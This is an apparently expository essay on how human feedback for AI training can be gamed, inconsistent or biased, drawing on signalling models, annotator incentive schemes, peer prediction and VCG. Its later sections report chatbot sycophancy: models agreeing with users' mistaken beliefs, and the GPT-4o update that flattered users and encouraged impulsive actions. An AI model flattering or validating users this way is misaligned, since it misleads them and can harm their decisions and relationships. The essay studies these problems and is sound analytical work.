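| Change in score when time spent doubles, with the tool | – | −0.7 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with five stars, per extra point of score | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

The decline in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the later sample had only 1,659 hired workers. Other things also changed over these years, including the tasks that employers wanted done, so language models may not explain the whole difference. Galdin and Silbert could detect only the website's own tool, so some applications they counted as written without it may have been written with ChatGPT.

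Spence's model of education would predict this change. Writing a good application used to take less effort for able workers than for others. Once a tool lets everyone write one with almost no effort, less able workers have no reason not to.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a signalling model to the earlier data and then simulated the same market without written applications. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, while the least able fifth got 14% more. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to judge them by. The actual change in hiring may have been smaller, because the simulation removes the signal completely and real employers in 2024 still gave it some weight.

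Written feedback to AI systems probably faces a similar problem, though the evidence from job applications doesn't measure it. Developers sometimes ask annotators to justify their choices, as MultiPref did. This used to discourage careless clicking, because it was tedious to invent a plausible justification for an answer they hadn't read. A language model can now write one for either choice within seconds. Annotators may also let the model choose, so the developer doesn't get the human preference it paid for.

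But the effort of writing an explanation never showed that the stated preference was true, because a careful liar could always explain a false choice well. When writing takes little effort, the main loss is evidence that an annotator paid attention. Easier writing can also help honest people who know what they want but struggle to express it.

### Muddled information

Suppose one user spends 60 seconds on an answer they like. Another naturally spends 30 seconds but leaves the page open for 30 more to influence the algorithm. If every user added 30 seconds, the developer could subtract them, but when only some do, the developer can't tell an interested user from a strategic one.

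Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, built a general model of this problem. Each person has a natural action, which they would take if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how cheaply they can exaggerate it. In the case of web searches, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* treats a website's relevance as its natural action, while gaming ability reflects how easily and willingly its owners manipulate search rankings. A set of slides by Frankel and Kartik, *Improving Information*, gives the payoff in the leading example as

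stakes × (receiver's estimate of the natural action) − (action − natural action)² / (gaming ability)

Suppose a developer's estimate rises by w for each extra unit of action. A person then does best to exaggerate by

gaming ability × stakes × w / 2

The next table assumes that natural actions and gaming abilities vary equally and independently, and that the developer uses the most accurate straight-line estimate.

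| Stakes | Weight on each unit of action (w) | Exaggeration per unit of gaming ability | Variation in actions that reflects natural actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 20% |

When the stakes are 4, for example, each person's action equals their natural action plus their gaming ability. These two each account for half of the variation in actions, so the developer is right to discount what it sees by half. At higher stakes, actions reveal more about who is good at gaming and less about what people would naturally do.

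The freelancers' writing tool had a similar effect because not everyone used it. A high score could mean that a worker had put effort into an application, or just that they had a paid subscription.

Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot company shared reading times with advertisers, users might change how long they spent reading to influence the advertisements, and the company would learn less about which answers they liked.

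*Stakes and Signals* complicates the prediction with a natural experiment in Brazil. It compared similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which suggests that rich students had prepared more for it. Yet scores on the entrance exam better predicted how students did at university. Preparation may have taught skills or shown determination that would also help them there.

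Whether gaming spoils feedback may depend on why some people exaggerate more than others. If they exaggerate more because they understand the algorithm better, their exaggeration reveals little about their preferences. If they exaggerate more because they care more about the result, it could help a developer who wants to know how strongly people feel.

A developer can limit the damage by responding less to the data, which makes exaggeration less worthwhile. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) studies a designer who wants a rule whose results match natural actions as closely as possible. In the example with stakes of 4, reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.46. But people then exaggerate less, so a developer looking only at the new data would want to raise the weight to about 0.6. If people expect this, they will exaggerate more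 again. The lower weight helps only if the developer commits to it before collecting the feedback and people believe the commitment.

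## Can payments, checks and penalties make lying costly?

A developer can check some feedback and penalize false or careless answers, rather than give all feedback less weight. Some animals seem to keep one another honest in a similar way, with signals that take almost no effort to produce but get the sender into trouble when they are false. Checks can also make paid annotators more careful when questions have right answers, but on questions of taste the same checks can reward people for lying.

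### Free badges and costly fights

In 1985, Magnus Enquist published a model in which a signal is honest even though it costs nothing to send. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, restates it with explicit payoffs. Two animals want the same piece of food. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. Both show a badge at the same moment. In the honest equilibrium, strong animals show badge A and weak animals show badge B. An animal attacks a rival that shows the same badge. If the badges differ, the animal showing B flees, and the animal showing A waits a moment before attacking so that its rival can escape unharmed.

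A weak animal could bluff by showing badge A. Weak rivals would then flee and leave it the food, but strong rivals would attack it immediately. Bluffing doesn't pay if

C₁ − C₀ > V / 2

where V is the value of the food, C₀ is the cost of fighting an equal and C₁ is the cost of being attacked by a stronger animal. The table shows a weak animal's payoffs when V is 10, C₀ is 2 and C₁ is 9.

| | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival | Average |
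|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bluffing | −9 | 10 | 0.5 |

If C₁ were only 5, bluffing would bring an average of 2.5 and honesty would break down.

Hurd also shows that lowering the payoff from showing badge A can destroy honesty, the opposite of what Zahavi's principle would suggest. Suppose a strong animal loses 1 by fighting a weak one. Its average payoff is 6.5 if it shows badge A, and 6 if it shows badge B and then attacks. It gains little from badge A because it would beat weak rivals anyway. If showing badge A reduced its payoff by more than 0.5, a strong animal would therefore hide its strength.

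The best-known evidence of punishment comes from paper wasps, which attack rivals that researchers have painted to look like strong fighters. Queens whose black facial markings are more broken up tend to rank higher. These markings make up less than 1% of the black on a wasp's body, so they probably take few resources to produce, according to *Social costs are an underappreciated force for honest signalling in animal aggregations* (Webster, Ligon and Leighton, 2018). The paint itself doesn't seem to provoke the attacks. In a 2004 experiment by Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale, paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern did not make fights worse, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*.

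In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) tested how rivals recognise a false face by changing wasp queens' faces and behaviour separately. They painted some queens to look stronger, gave others a hormone substitute that made them behave more dominantly, did both to a third group, and left a control group's appearance and behaviour unchanged. Each queen then spent two hours with an untreated rival of similar size. The experiment had 81 pairs, and the person who scored the videos did not know which treatment each queen had received.

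Queens with only a stronger-looking face received more aggression than any other group. Those with only the hormone treatment had trouble getting rivals to submit. Queens that both looked and behaved stronger had neither problem, which suggests that rivals responded to the mismatch between appearance and behavior, not to the face alone.

The markings may mean different things in different places, which could partly explain the dispute over whether they show status. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* found substantial differences between six populations, partly related to body size, temperature and parasites.

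Webster and colleagues describe a similar experiment with chameleons, which brighten when they are aggressive and darken when they submit. Chameleons whose altered colours did not match their behaviour received more physical aggression than honest controls. But animals may also attack any rival that looks strong, and a bluffer then suffers because it is worse at fighting. Most studies cannot distinguish this from punishment for a mismatch, and Webster and colleagues found that most had not tested whether weak animals suffer more.

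### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishing liars takes time and effort, and the punisher risks injury. Fraser compares this to the free-rider problem in cooperative groups. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes liars, but each individual would do better to leave it to others.

The wasps may avoid this problem because the punisher benefits. When a rival looks strong but behaves weakly, a wasp can keep fighting to find out how strong the rival really is. If the rival is weak, the wasp ends up with a higher rank than if it had trusted the rival's face. Tibbetts and Izzo therefore see the punishment as a by-product of self-interest.

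*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulated punishment that benefits the punisher. The 3,000 simulated animals belonged to three classes with different fighting abilities, and 85% of them began as liars. The winner of a fight took a larger share of the loser's resources if the loser had lied. For example, a winner from the middle class took 50% from an honest loser and 75% from a dishonest one. Severe punishment eventually eliminated lying, but under somewhat milder punishment lying persisted at rates that differed between classes.

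People who share an AI system are in a worse position than the wasps, although this is an inference from the animal work. None of them would gain enough from catching an exaggerator to justify investigating, so the developer has to pay for the checks and also needs a way to recognise a false answer.

### What an unchecked annotator saves

Paid annotators often have no stake in how the finished system behaves, so their main temptation is to save effort. Suppose an annotator must compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and values the effort of reading them properly at £400 and the effort of clicking at random at £50. If the developer pays a flat £600, the annotator gains £200 by reading properly and £550 by clicking at random. A higher flat fee would attract more annotators, but each would still gain £350 more by clicking at random.

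The developer could instead hide ten test questions with known answers among the pairs and pay £200 plus a £400 bonus for getting at least nine right. If careful annotators answer 95% of them correctly and random clicking gets 50% right, a careful annotator has about a 91% chance of winning the bonus, compared with 1% for someone clicking at random.

| | Effort | Gain with a flat £600 | Average gain with the bonus |
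|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | £400 | £200 | £166 |
| Clicks at random | £50 | £550 | £154 |

The bonus must be at least about £388 for careful reading to be the better choice. It gives people a reason to answer well because the penalty for carelessness hardly affects careful people.

### Hidden test questions

Annotators can also read only some of the pairs, and they may choose how many to read based on what it takes to pass the test. Suppose the developer hides 100 test questions instead of ten and sets the pass mark at 80. An annotator who reads four fifths of the pairs and guesses the rest would average 86 correct answers and pass about 96% of the time. That saves £70 of effort and reduces the expected bonus by only about £15. To discourage this, the developer has to raise the pass mark closer to 95, but then some careful annotators will fail through bad luck.

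*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyses this problem for contracts that pay a base fee plus a bonus. The developer estimates how much effort an annotator made from n test answers and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. With a fixed level of effort, uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as n grew. But annotators can choose their effort after learning the terms of the contract. If the developer wants to keep them at the intended level, the variance of the result can, in the worst case, shrink only in proportion to

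1 / √(n × log n)

Raising the number of test questions from 25 to 100 divides this by only about 2.4, much less than you would expect from ordinary statistics. The remaining uncertainty costs the developer money because most people dislike risk and want extra pay when they might unfairly lose a bonus.

The analysis suggests that the questions should have clear answers, because a wrong answer gives no information about effort when people are equally divided on the question. They should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't spot them and be careful only on those. The researchers propose using an existing reward model to find pairs of responses where it is very confident which one people prefer, then having experts remove unsuitable pairs. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most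 confident tenth.

They tried this with 90 annotators from the recruitment website Prolific. Some test questions were ordinary-looking pairs selected by the reward model, and others contained an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every test question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who made a mistake. The gap was wider when the test questions were ordinary-looking pairs, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. The comparison doesn't show how much a bonus would improve anyone's work.

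Hidden questions can catch some strategic lies too. In the earlier voting example, two labellers pulled down response A by claiming to prefer C, a response nobody liked. A comparison between A and C has a clear answer, so it would make a good test question. But someone who lies only about contested comparisons, such as those between a blunt answer and a gentle one, can still get every clear question right and collect the bonus.

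### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

Developers can't easily hide test questions among the conversations of ordinary users, who write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users two answers from models of different strength. An attentive user should usually prefer the stronger model, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. In their formula,

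chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often an attentive person would choose it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and one with an attentiveness of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

The developer has to learn μ from another source. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if the two models are close in quality (μ = 0.6), or clicking at random 80% of the time if the stronger model always gives the better answer (μ = 1). Cai and Li suggest that experts could estimate μ by labelling a few dozen examples.

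They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person. Keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by between 1 and 6 percentage points in the main tests. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal and brought no improvement. The simulated users had no tastes of their own, so the tests could not show what would happen to someone who preferred the weaker model's style.

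### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction does without known answers. It pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports on the same questions.

Suppose Priya and Tom each judge whether a chatbot's answers are harmful. Out of every 100 answers, both think 68 are fine and 8 are harmful. Only Priya thinks another 12 are harmful, and only Tom thinks the remaining 12 are. Suppose also that the developer pays Priya whenever her report matches Tom's. If Tom is honest, she matches him 76% of the time by telling the truth, but 80% of the time by calling everything fine, which she can do without reading anything. Even when she thinks an answer is harmful, Tom disagrees 60% of the time, so she is more likely to match him by calling it fine. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, call this over-reporting of the majority answer.

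Multi-task peer prediction corrects it by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Priya gains a point if her report on a question matches Tom's, and loses a point if it matches his report on a different question.

| Priya's strategy | Matches on the same question | Matches on different questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 76% | 68% | 0.08 |
| Always "fine" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
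| Always "harmful" | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Reverses every judgement | 24% | 32% | −0.08 |

Honesty now gives Priya the best average score as long as Tom is honest, but only by 0.08 points. If careful reading takes effort worth 35p more per question than guessing, as in the earlier example, the developer must pay at least £4.38 per point to make it worthwhile.

The calculation also assumes that people care only about their average score. Developers often prefer a bonus for reaching a threshold, which can reward lying again. One method, the peer truth serum, gives more points for matches on rarer answers. For Priya and Tom, a match on "fine" would earn 1.25 points and a match on "harmful" would earn 5. Priya averages 1.25 points per question if she answers honestly and 1 if she always says "harmful". But always saying "harmful" raises her chance of getting 5 points from 8% to 20%, so she would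 do it if only the top score won a bonus.

A lottery solves this problem. If Priya's chance of winning a fixed prize is her score divided by 5, honesty gives her a 25% chance and always saying "harmful" gives her 20%. However, luck then has more influence on who gets paid. Zhang and colleagues reduce that influence by running several smaller lotteries. They also propose a new method for questions with two possible answers. The method fixes in advance how many times a person can give each answer and randomly changes any excess. If Priya has to call 20 in 100 answers harmful but calls everything fine, the method changes 20 of her reports at random. Her agreement with Tom then falls to 68%, below the 76% she would get by being honest.

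### When everyone takes the same shortcut

All these calculations assume that Tom is honest. If both always said "fine" under the simplest scheme, they would match every time and neither could gain by reading the answers, which makes this an uninformative equilibrium. The multi-task correction lowers their score to zero, but they could still coordinate on an easily seen feature of the answers. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are longer than a page, and both call only the long ones harmful. They match on every question and on half of the pairs of different questions, so each scores 0.5, more than six times the honest score.

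They don't have to meet to arrange this. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students who grade one another's essays can all notice length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Gao and colleagues prove that if people can use such cues, no scheme that relies only on their reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should be related, can guarantee that honesty is the best equilibrium for everyone. People were truthful in several experiments the paper cites, but in one they settled on uninformative answers.

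Gao and colleagues instead propose comparing an occasional report with a trusted evaluator's judgement and paying a flat amount for the rest. Suppose careful reading takes extra effort worth 35p to the rater and raises the chance of matching the evaluator from 50% to 95%, and a match on a checked report earns £10. Checking 8% of reports is enough to make careful reading worthwhile, because reading carefully then raises the rater's expected pay by 0.08 × 0.45 × £10, or 36p. Other raters' answers don't affect the payment, so raters gain nothing from a shared shortcut unless it also predicts the evaluator's judgement. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a condition met by all the applicable peer-prediction schemes they knew of, this method needs fewer trusted checks than combining checks with peer prediction.

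Many peer-prediction schemes also assume a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how people's answers are related. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that honesty remains close to an equilibrium without it if the pool is large and its members' beliefs are drawn from the same varied population. Intuitively, a lie tailored to one person's beliefs is less likely to work on a diverse crowd.

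Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to language models instead of human annotators. A small model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after it is given a second model's answer. The second model is rewarded for the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the estimate rises from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. In one test, rewards from an expert with 135 million parameters recovered most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training. This is encouraging for questions with correct answers, but it provides little evidence about whether human annotators would avoid shared shortcuts.

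### Charging people for their effect on others

A strategic labeller wants to change the system, so a payment for accuracy may not be enough to stop them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) method, named after three economists, charges people for that influence. Everyone reports how much they value each possible system, and the developer chooses the one with the highest total. Each person then pays

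(others' best total without this person) − (others' total under the chosen system)

In the earlier example with detail and warmth, labeller 1 made response B win by lying. Labeller 2 valued A at 0.5 and B at 0. The table adds VCG payments.

| Labeller 1's report | Chosen response | Value to labeller 1 | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| False | B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

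Because of the lie, labeller 2 loses the 0.5 that A was worth to them, and labeller 1 has to pay that amount. More generally, a person's net gain is their own value plus everyone else's reported value, minus an amount they can't affect. The developer already chooses the system with the highest total reported value, so reporting honestly gives each person their best result, whatever the others report.

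Honest people sometimes pay too. Without labeller 2, the developer would have chosen B, which labeller 1 prefers by 0.25, so an honest labeller 2 pays 0.25. The median rule needs no payments, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting charges everyone according to the same price list, whereas VCG calculates each person's charge from other people's reports.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to a company that trains one language model for several groups. Each group submits its own reward model, and the company maximises the total reward while limiting how far the language model moves from its starting point. The paper shows that groups can usually gain by misreporting without payments, and that an extended form of VCG makes honesty each group's best choice.

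The method would be easier to use with five organisations than with 10,000 raters. Calculating each person's payment requires estimating the system the others would have got without them, which could mean a separate training run for each person. Real training also only approximates the best system, which weakens the guarantee. An and Du warn of a related danger in auctions run by neural networks, where a weak search for profitable lies can make a payment rule look safer than it is.

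VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose two people each prefer system B to system A by 1, and everyone else prefers A to B by a total of 10. If the two people both claim to prefer B by 100, B wins. Neither pays, because the other's claim alone is enough for B to win.

### Earning influence through accuracy

A developer can also reward accurate labellers with more influence instead of money. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes a scheme for labellers who give feedback over many rounds. The system weights each labeller's feedback according to how accurate their earlier feedback proved.

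Exaggeration can backfire under such a scheme. Suppose a labeller believes the next user has a 70% chance of preferring answer A, and loses weight in proportion to the squared error of their forecast. The expected squared error is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for an exaggerated forecast of 100%. The exaggeration may move the system further in this round, but on average it reduces the labeller's influence later.

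Hao and Duan prove that their scheme keeps feedback truthful, and that its total shortfall compared with following the most accurate labeller grows only with √T, where T is the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the shortfall is about ten times as large, whereas under simple averaging it can be a hundred times as large. But losing future influence won't deter someone who plans to label only once, or who can return under a new name.

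### When a check punishes honesty

A judgment can be checked for accuracy only if there is a fact to compare it with. An expert can check whether a claim about a drug dose is right. But if an annotator prefers blunt answers to gentle ones, no fact about the answers could show that preference to be false.

Suppose two of the ten test questions in the earlier contract depend on bluntness, and the answer key follows the majority's preference for gentle replies. An annotator who reads everything carefully but prefers blunt replies has only about a 7% chance of getting nine right. The annotator could raise that chance to 91%, and the expected bonus by about £340, by lying and giving the answers most people would give.

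This could happen by accident when a reward model selects the test questions. Even on the pairs where the model is most confident, some human labels differ from its prediction, and these may include sincere minority preferences as well as mistakes. Cai and Li's formula similarly doesn't allow for an attentive user who usually prefers the weaker model, so the developer would probably mistake such a user for someone who clicks at random and discard their feedback.

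Peer prediction can work without everyone agreeing, but it depends on how their tastes are related. If Priya's taste were the opposite of Tom's, she would score −0.08 for honest answers and 0.08 for reversing every judgement. Hao and Duan's approach raises the question of whose preferences count as accurate. If the standard is what most users choose, a labeller from a minority can keep their influence only by predicting the majority's choices instead of reporting their own preferences.

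VCG avoids this problem because it never compares a preference with a correct answer. People in a minority pay only if their reports change the outcome for others. But like quadratic voting with money, VCG favours people who can afford to pay.

A developer can protect annotators who sincerely hold minority views by testing attention only on questions with clear answers and attaching no reward or penalty to contested ones. Careless annotators would still lose their bonuses, but anyone who wanted to steer the system could lie about the contested questions without penalty.

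## Can honest feedback still mislead the learner?

A penalty for lying deters only people who are tempted to lie. Suppose a rater believes that antibiotics cure colds and approves of a chatbot's answer that agrees. If the developer could detect every insincere rating and charged £5 for it, the rater would pay nothing for the mistaken approval but £5 for a correct disapproval, because the disapproval would be insincere. Raising the charge would make the rater more likely to repeat the error.

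A test question about antibiotics could catch this mistake, but it would reward knowledge rather than honesty.

### The same person, different answers

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who contradicted themselves in two feedback datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers out of 100, and the same exchange sometimes came up more than once. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

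Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 37% of similar pairs in PluriHarms and 56% in PRISM. Their overall counts for PRISM conflict, with 20% of pairs inconsistent in one place and 55% in another. Some of the similar prompts in PluriHarms did differ in harmfulness. For three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of people's scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 apart.

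These annotators had no obvious reason to lie, and each score may have matched what they thought at the time. A developer can detect inconsistent scoring by repeating some questions. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Paying people to be consistent would be riskier, because an annotator could earn the full amount by scoring everything 50.

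To find out how inconsistency affects pooled judgements, the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

(variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings)

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

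The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper's main figure, 18.6% of verdicts flipped, is close to the combined total of 28 out of 150. Removing the less consistent half may therefore have flipped only 17 prompts, or 11%. The share could be lower still in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

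The flipped verdicts also weren't necessarily improvements. Suppose one annotator rates a worried parent's question about self-harm 10 for harmfulness and a request for methods 90, while another rates both 90. The first annotator distinguishes between the prompts but looks less consistent, because both prompts belong to the same theme. Removing annotators like the first would favour those who treat any mention of a dangerous subject as harmful. That could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings.

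### When people sincerely prefer agreement

Averaging many ratings reduces random noise, but it can't remove an error that most raters share. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) describes each rating as the true value plus a bias and random noise. If the noise is typically about 20 points, it moves the average of 10,000 independent ratings by only about 0.2. But if all the raters are also 5 points too generous, the average remains about 5 points too high.

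One such bias may produce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief, the reward model learns to score agreement above correction. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more common.

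A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before this training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores about 0.41 higher. The table shows the effect of training for different values of λ, which sets how strongly the developer holds the model near its starting point.

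| | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| λ = 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| λ = 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |

Four in ten raters preferred the correction, but in the last row the model corrects the user only about a third of the time. This can happen even when every rater answers honestly.

Training doesn't always increase agreement, even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten equally likely corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 2% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The tenth scores so highly that the average correction scores slightly above the agreeing answer, so gentle training would make agreement a little less common.

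To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement as the number of candidates grew, while on the remaining majority it produced less.

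Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, the problem should be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, since the rater and the user are then the same person. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. If they are right, having a personal stake in an answer could make someone's rating more sincere and also more favourable to sycophancy.

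A developer can compensate by subtracting points from answers that agree with a mistaken belief. In the example above, subtracting 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%. However, the developer must be able to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when users only hint at what they believe.

Ghasemi and Crowley instead propose checking raters against a small set of facts or safety rules and giving less weight to those who often contradict them. Suppose biased raters outnumber accurate ones four to one, and each check reduces a biased rater's weight by 10% relative to an accurate rater's. After 50 checks, the biased group has about 2% as much influence as the accurate one. This could work for a mistake about antibiotics, but few fixed rules could determine whether a user was right to quarrel with a friend.

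### Flattery about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real disagreement from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot or one less inclined to take their side. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

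In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated a chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality when it took their side in a conflict. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Nobody established who was at fault in each conflict, so some of those who felt vindicated may have been right. But the experiment shows that people can sincerely give higher ratings to a chatbot that makes them less willing to make amends.

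*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that people want accurate and honest AI when they think about it, but reward whatever feels right in the moment. A person can have conflicting preferences, like Shirali's listener who is tempted by distracting songs, and a rating may honestly express only one of them. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results, such as whether a business survives or a relationship recovers. They acknowledge that this could reward useful lies, since exaggerating a treatment's benefits may persuade a patient to keep taking it. They would therefore require honesty even when a lie would bring a better result.

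### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, their ratings probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

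User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of these positive results, and later called that the wrong decision. Similar user preferences had shaped both the training and the user trial, so the trial was a poor way to detect a bias in those preferences.

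In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret following flattering advice. But counting return visits might not be enough, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Meta's heart emojis, which also predicted return visits, could have the same weakness.

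### Who can afford to give feedback?

Honest feedback can also mislead a developer if some people find it harder to give than others. A retired person may easily spare an hour for unpaid work, while a carer might have to pay someone to take over. A £5 fee is a larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Writing a good example answer may take a fluent writer ten minutes and someone working in a second language an hour.

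Suppose ten retired people want a chatbot's bluntness set at 8 out of 10, and ten carers want it at 2. Everyone cares equally about the result, but only eight of the retired people and two of the carers have time to respond. The average of their honest answers is 6.8, but it would have been 5 if everyone had responded. A developer might wrongly conclude that the carers who didn't respond didn't care much.

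If the developer knows how many people are in each group, it can correct the average by counting each carer's answer five times and each retired person's answer 1.25 times. But two carers then represent ten, so one unusual answer has a large effect. If one of them wanted 6 instead of 2, the corrected average would rise from 5 to 6. The two carers who found time to answer may also differ from the eight who didn't.

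Judgements of harm could depend on who responds. Li and colleagues found that more educated annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, while people with more experience of online toxicity rated them as more harmful. A demanding task that attracted mainly educated people might therefore produce a more permissive filter. The effect would probably be modest, because annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

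### Applying for benefits in Indonesia

Welfare programmes provide better evidence on who drops out when taking part requires effort. Economists have long suggested that time-consuming applications could direct aid to the poor, because rich people's time is worth more money. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested this in 400 Indonesian villages. The programme paid families an average of about $130 a year for six years and was meant for roughly the poorest 5%.

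In half of the villages, families had to travel to a registration site and wait to take a test based on their possessions. Applying took up to about half a day. In the other villages, officials drew up a list of families who might qualify, tested them at home and automatically enrolled those who passed.

Where families had to apply, 61% of those at the 5th percentile of household consumption did so, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. The table shows who received benefits.

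| | Families had to apply | Officials visited |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 5% of families | 16% | 7% |
| Richer half of families | 1% | 2.5% |

Requiring an application more than doubled the share of the poorest families who received help. But 84% of those families still received nothing, and about 40% never applied.

The effort of applying doesn't explain this result by itself. When the researchers moved the registration site about 1.6 kilometres closer, applications rose by 15%, but the mix of rich and poor applicants didn't detectably change. Their model suggests that richer families mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the test. Suppose applying costs every family $8 in lost time and passing is worth $400. A family with a 40% chance of passing can expect to gain $152 by applying, while one with a 1% chance can expect to lose $4.

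A developer has no similar test for how much someone needs a chatbot to change. People who care only slightly have no reason to expect the developer to reject their feedback, so a small effort may not distinguish them from people with more at stake.

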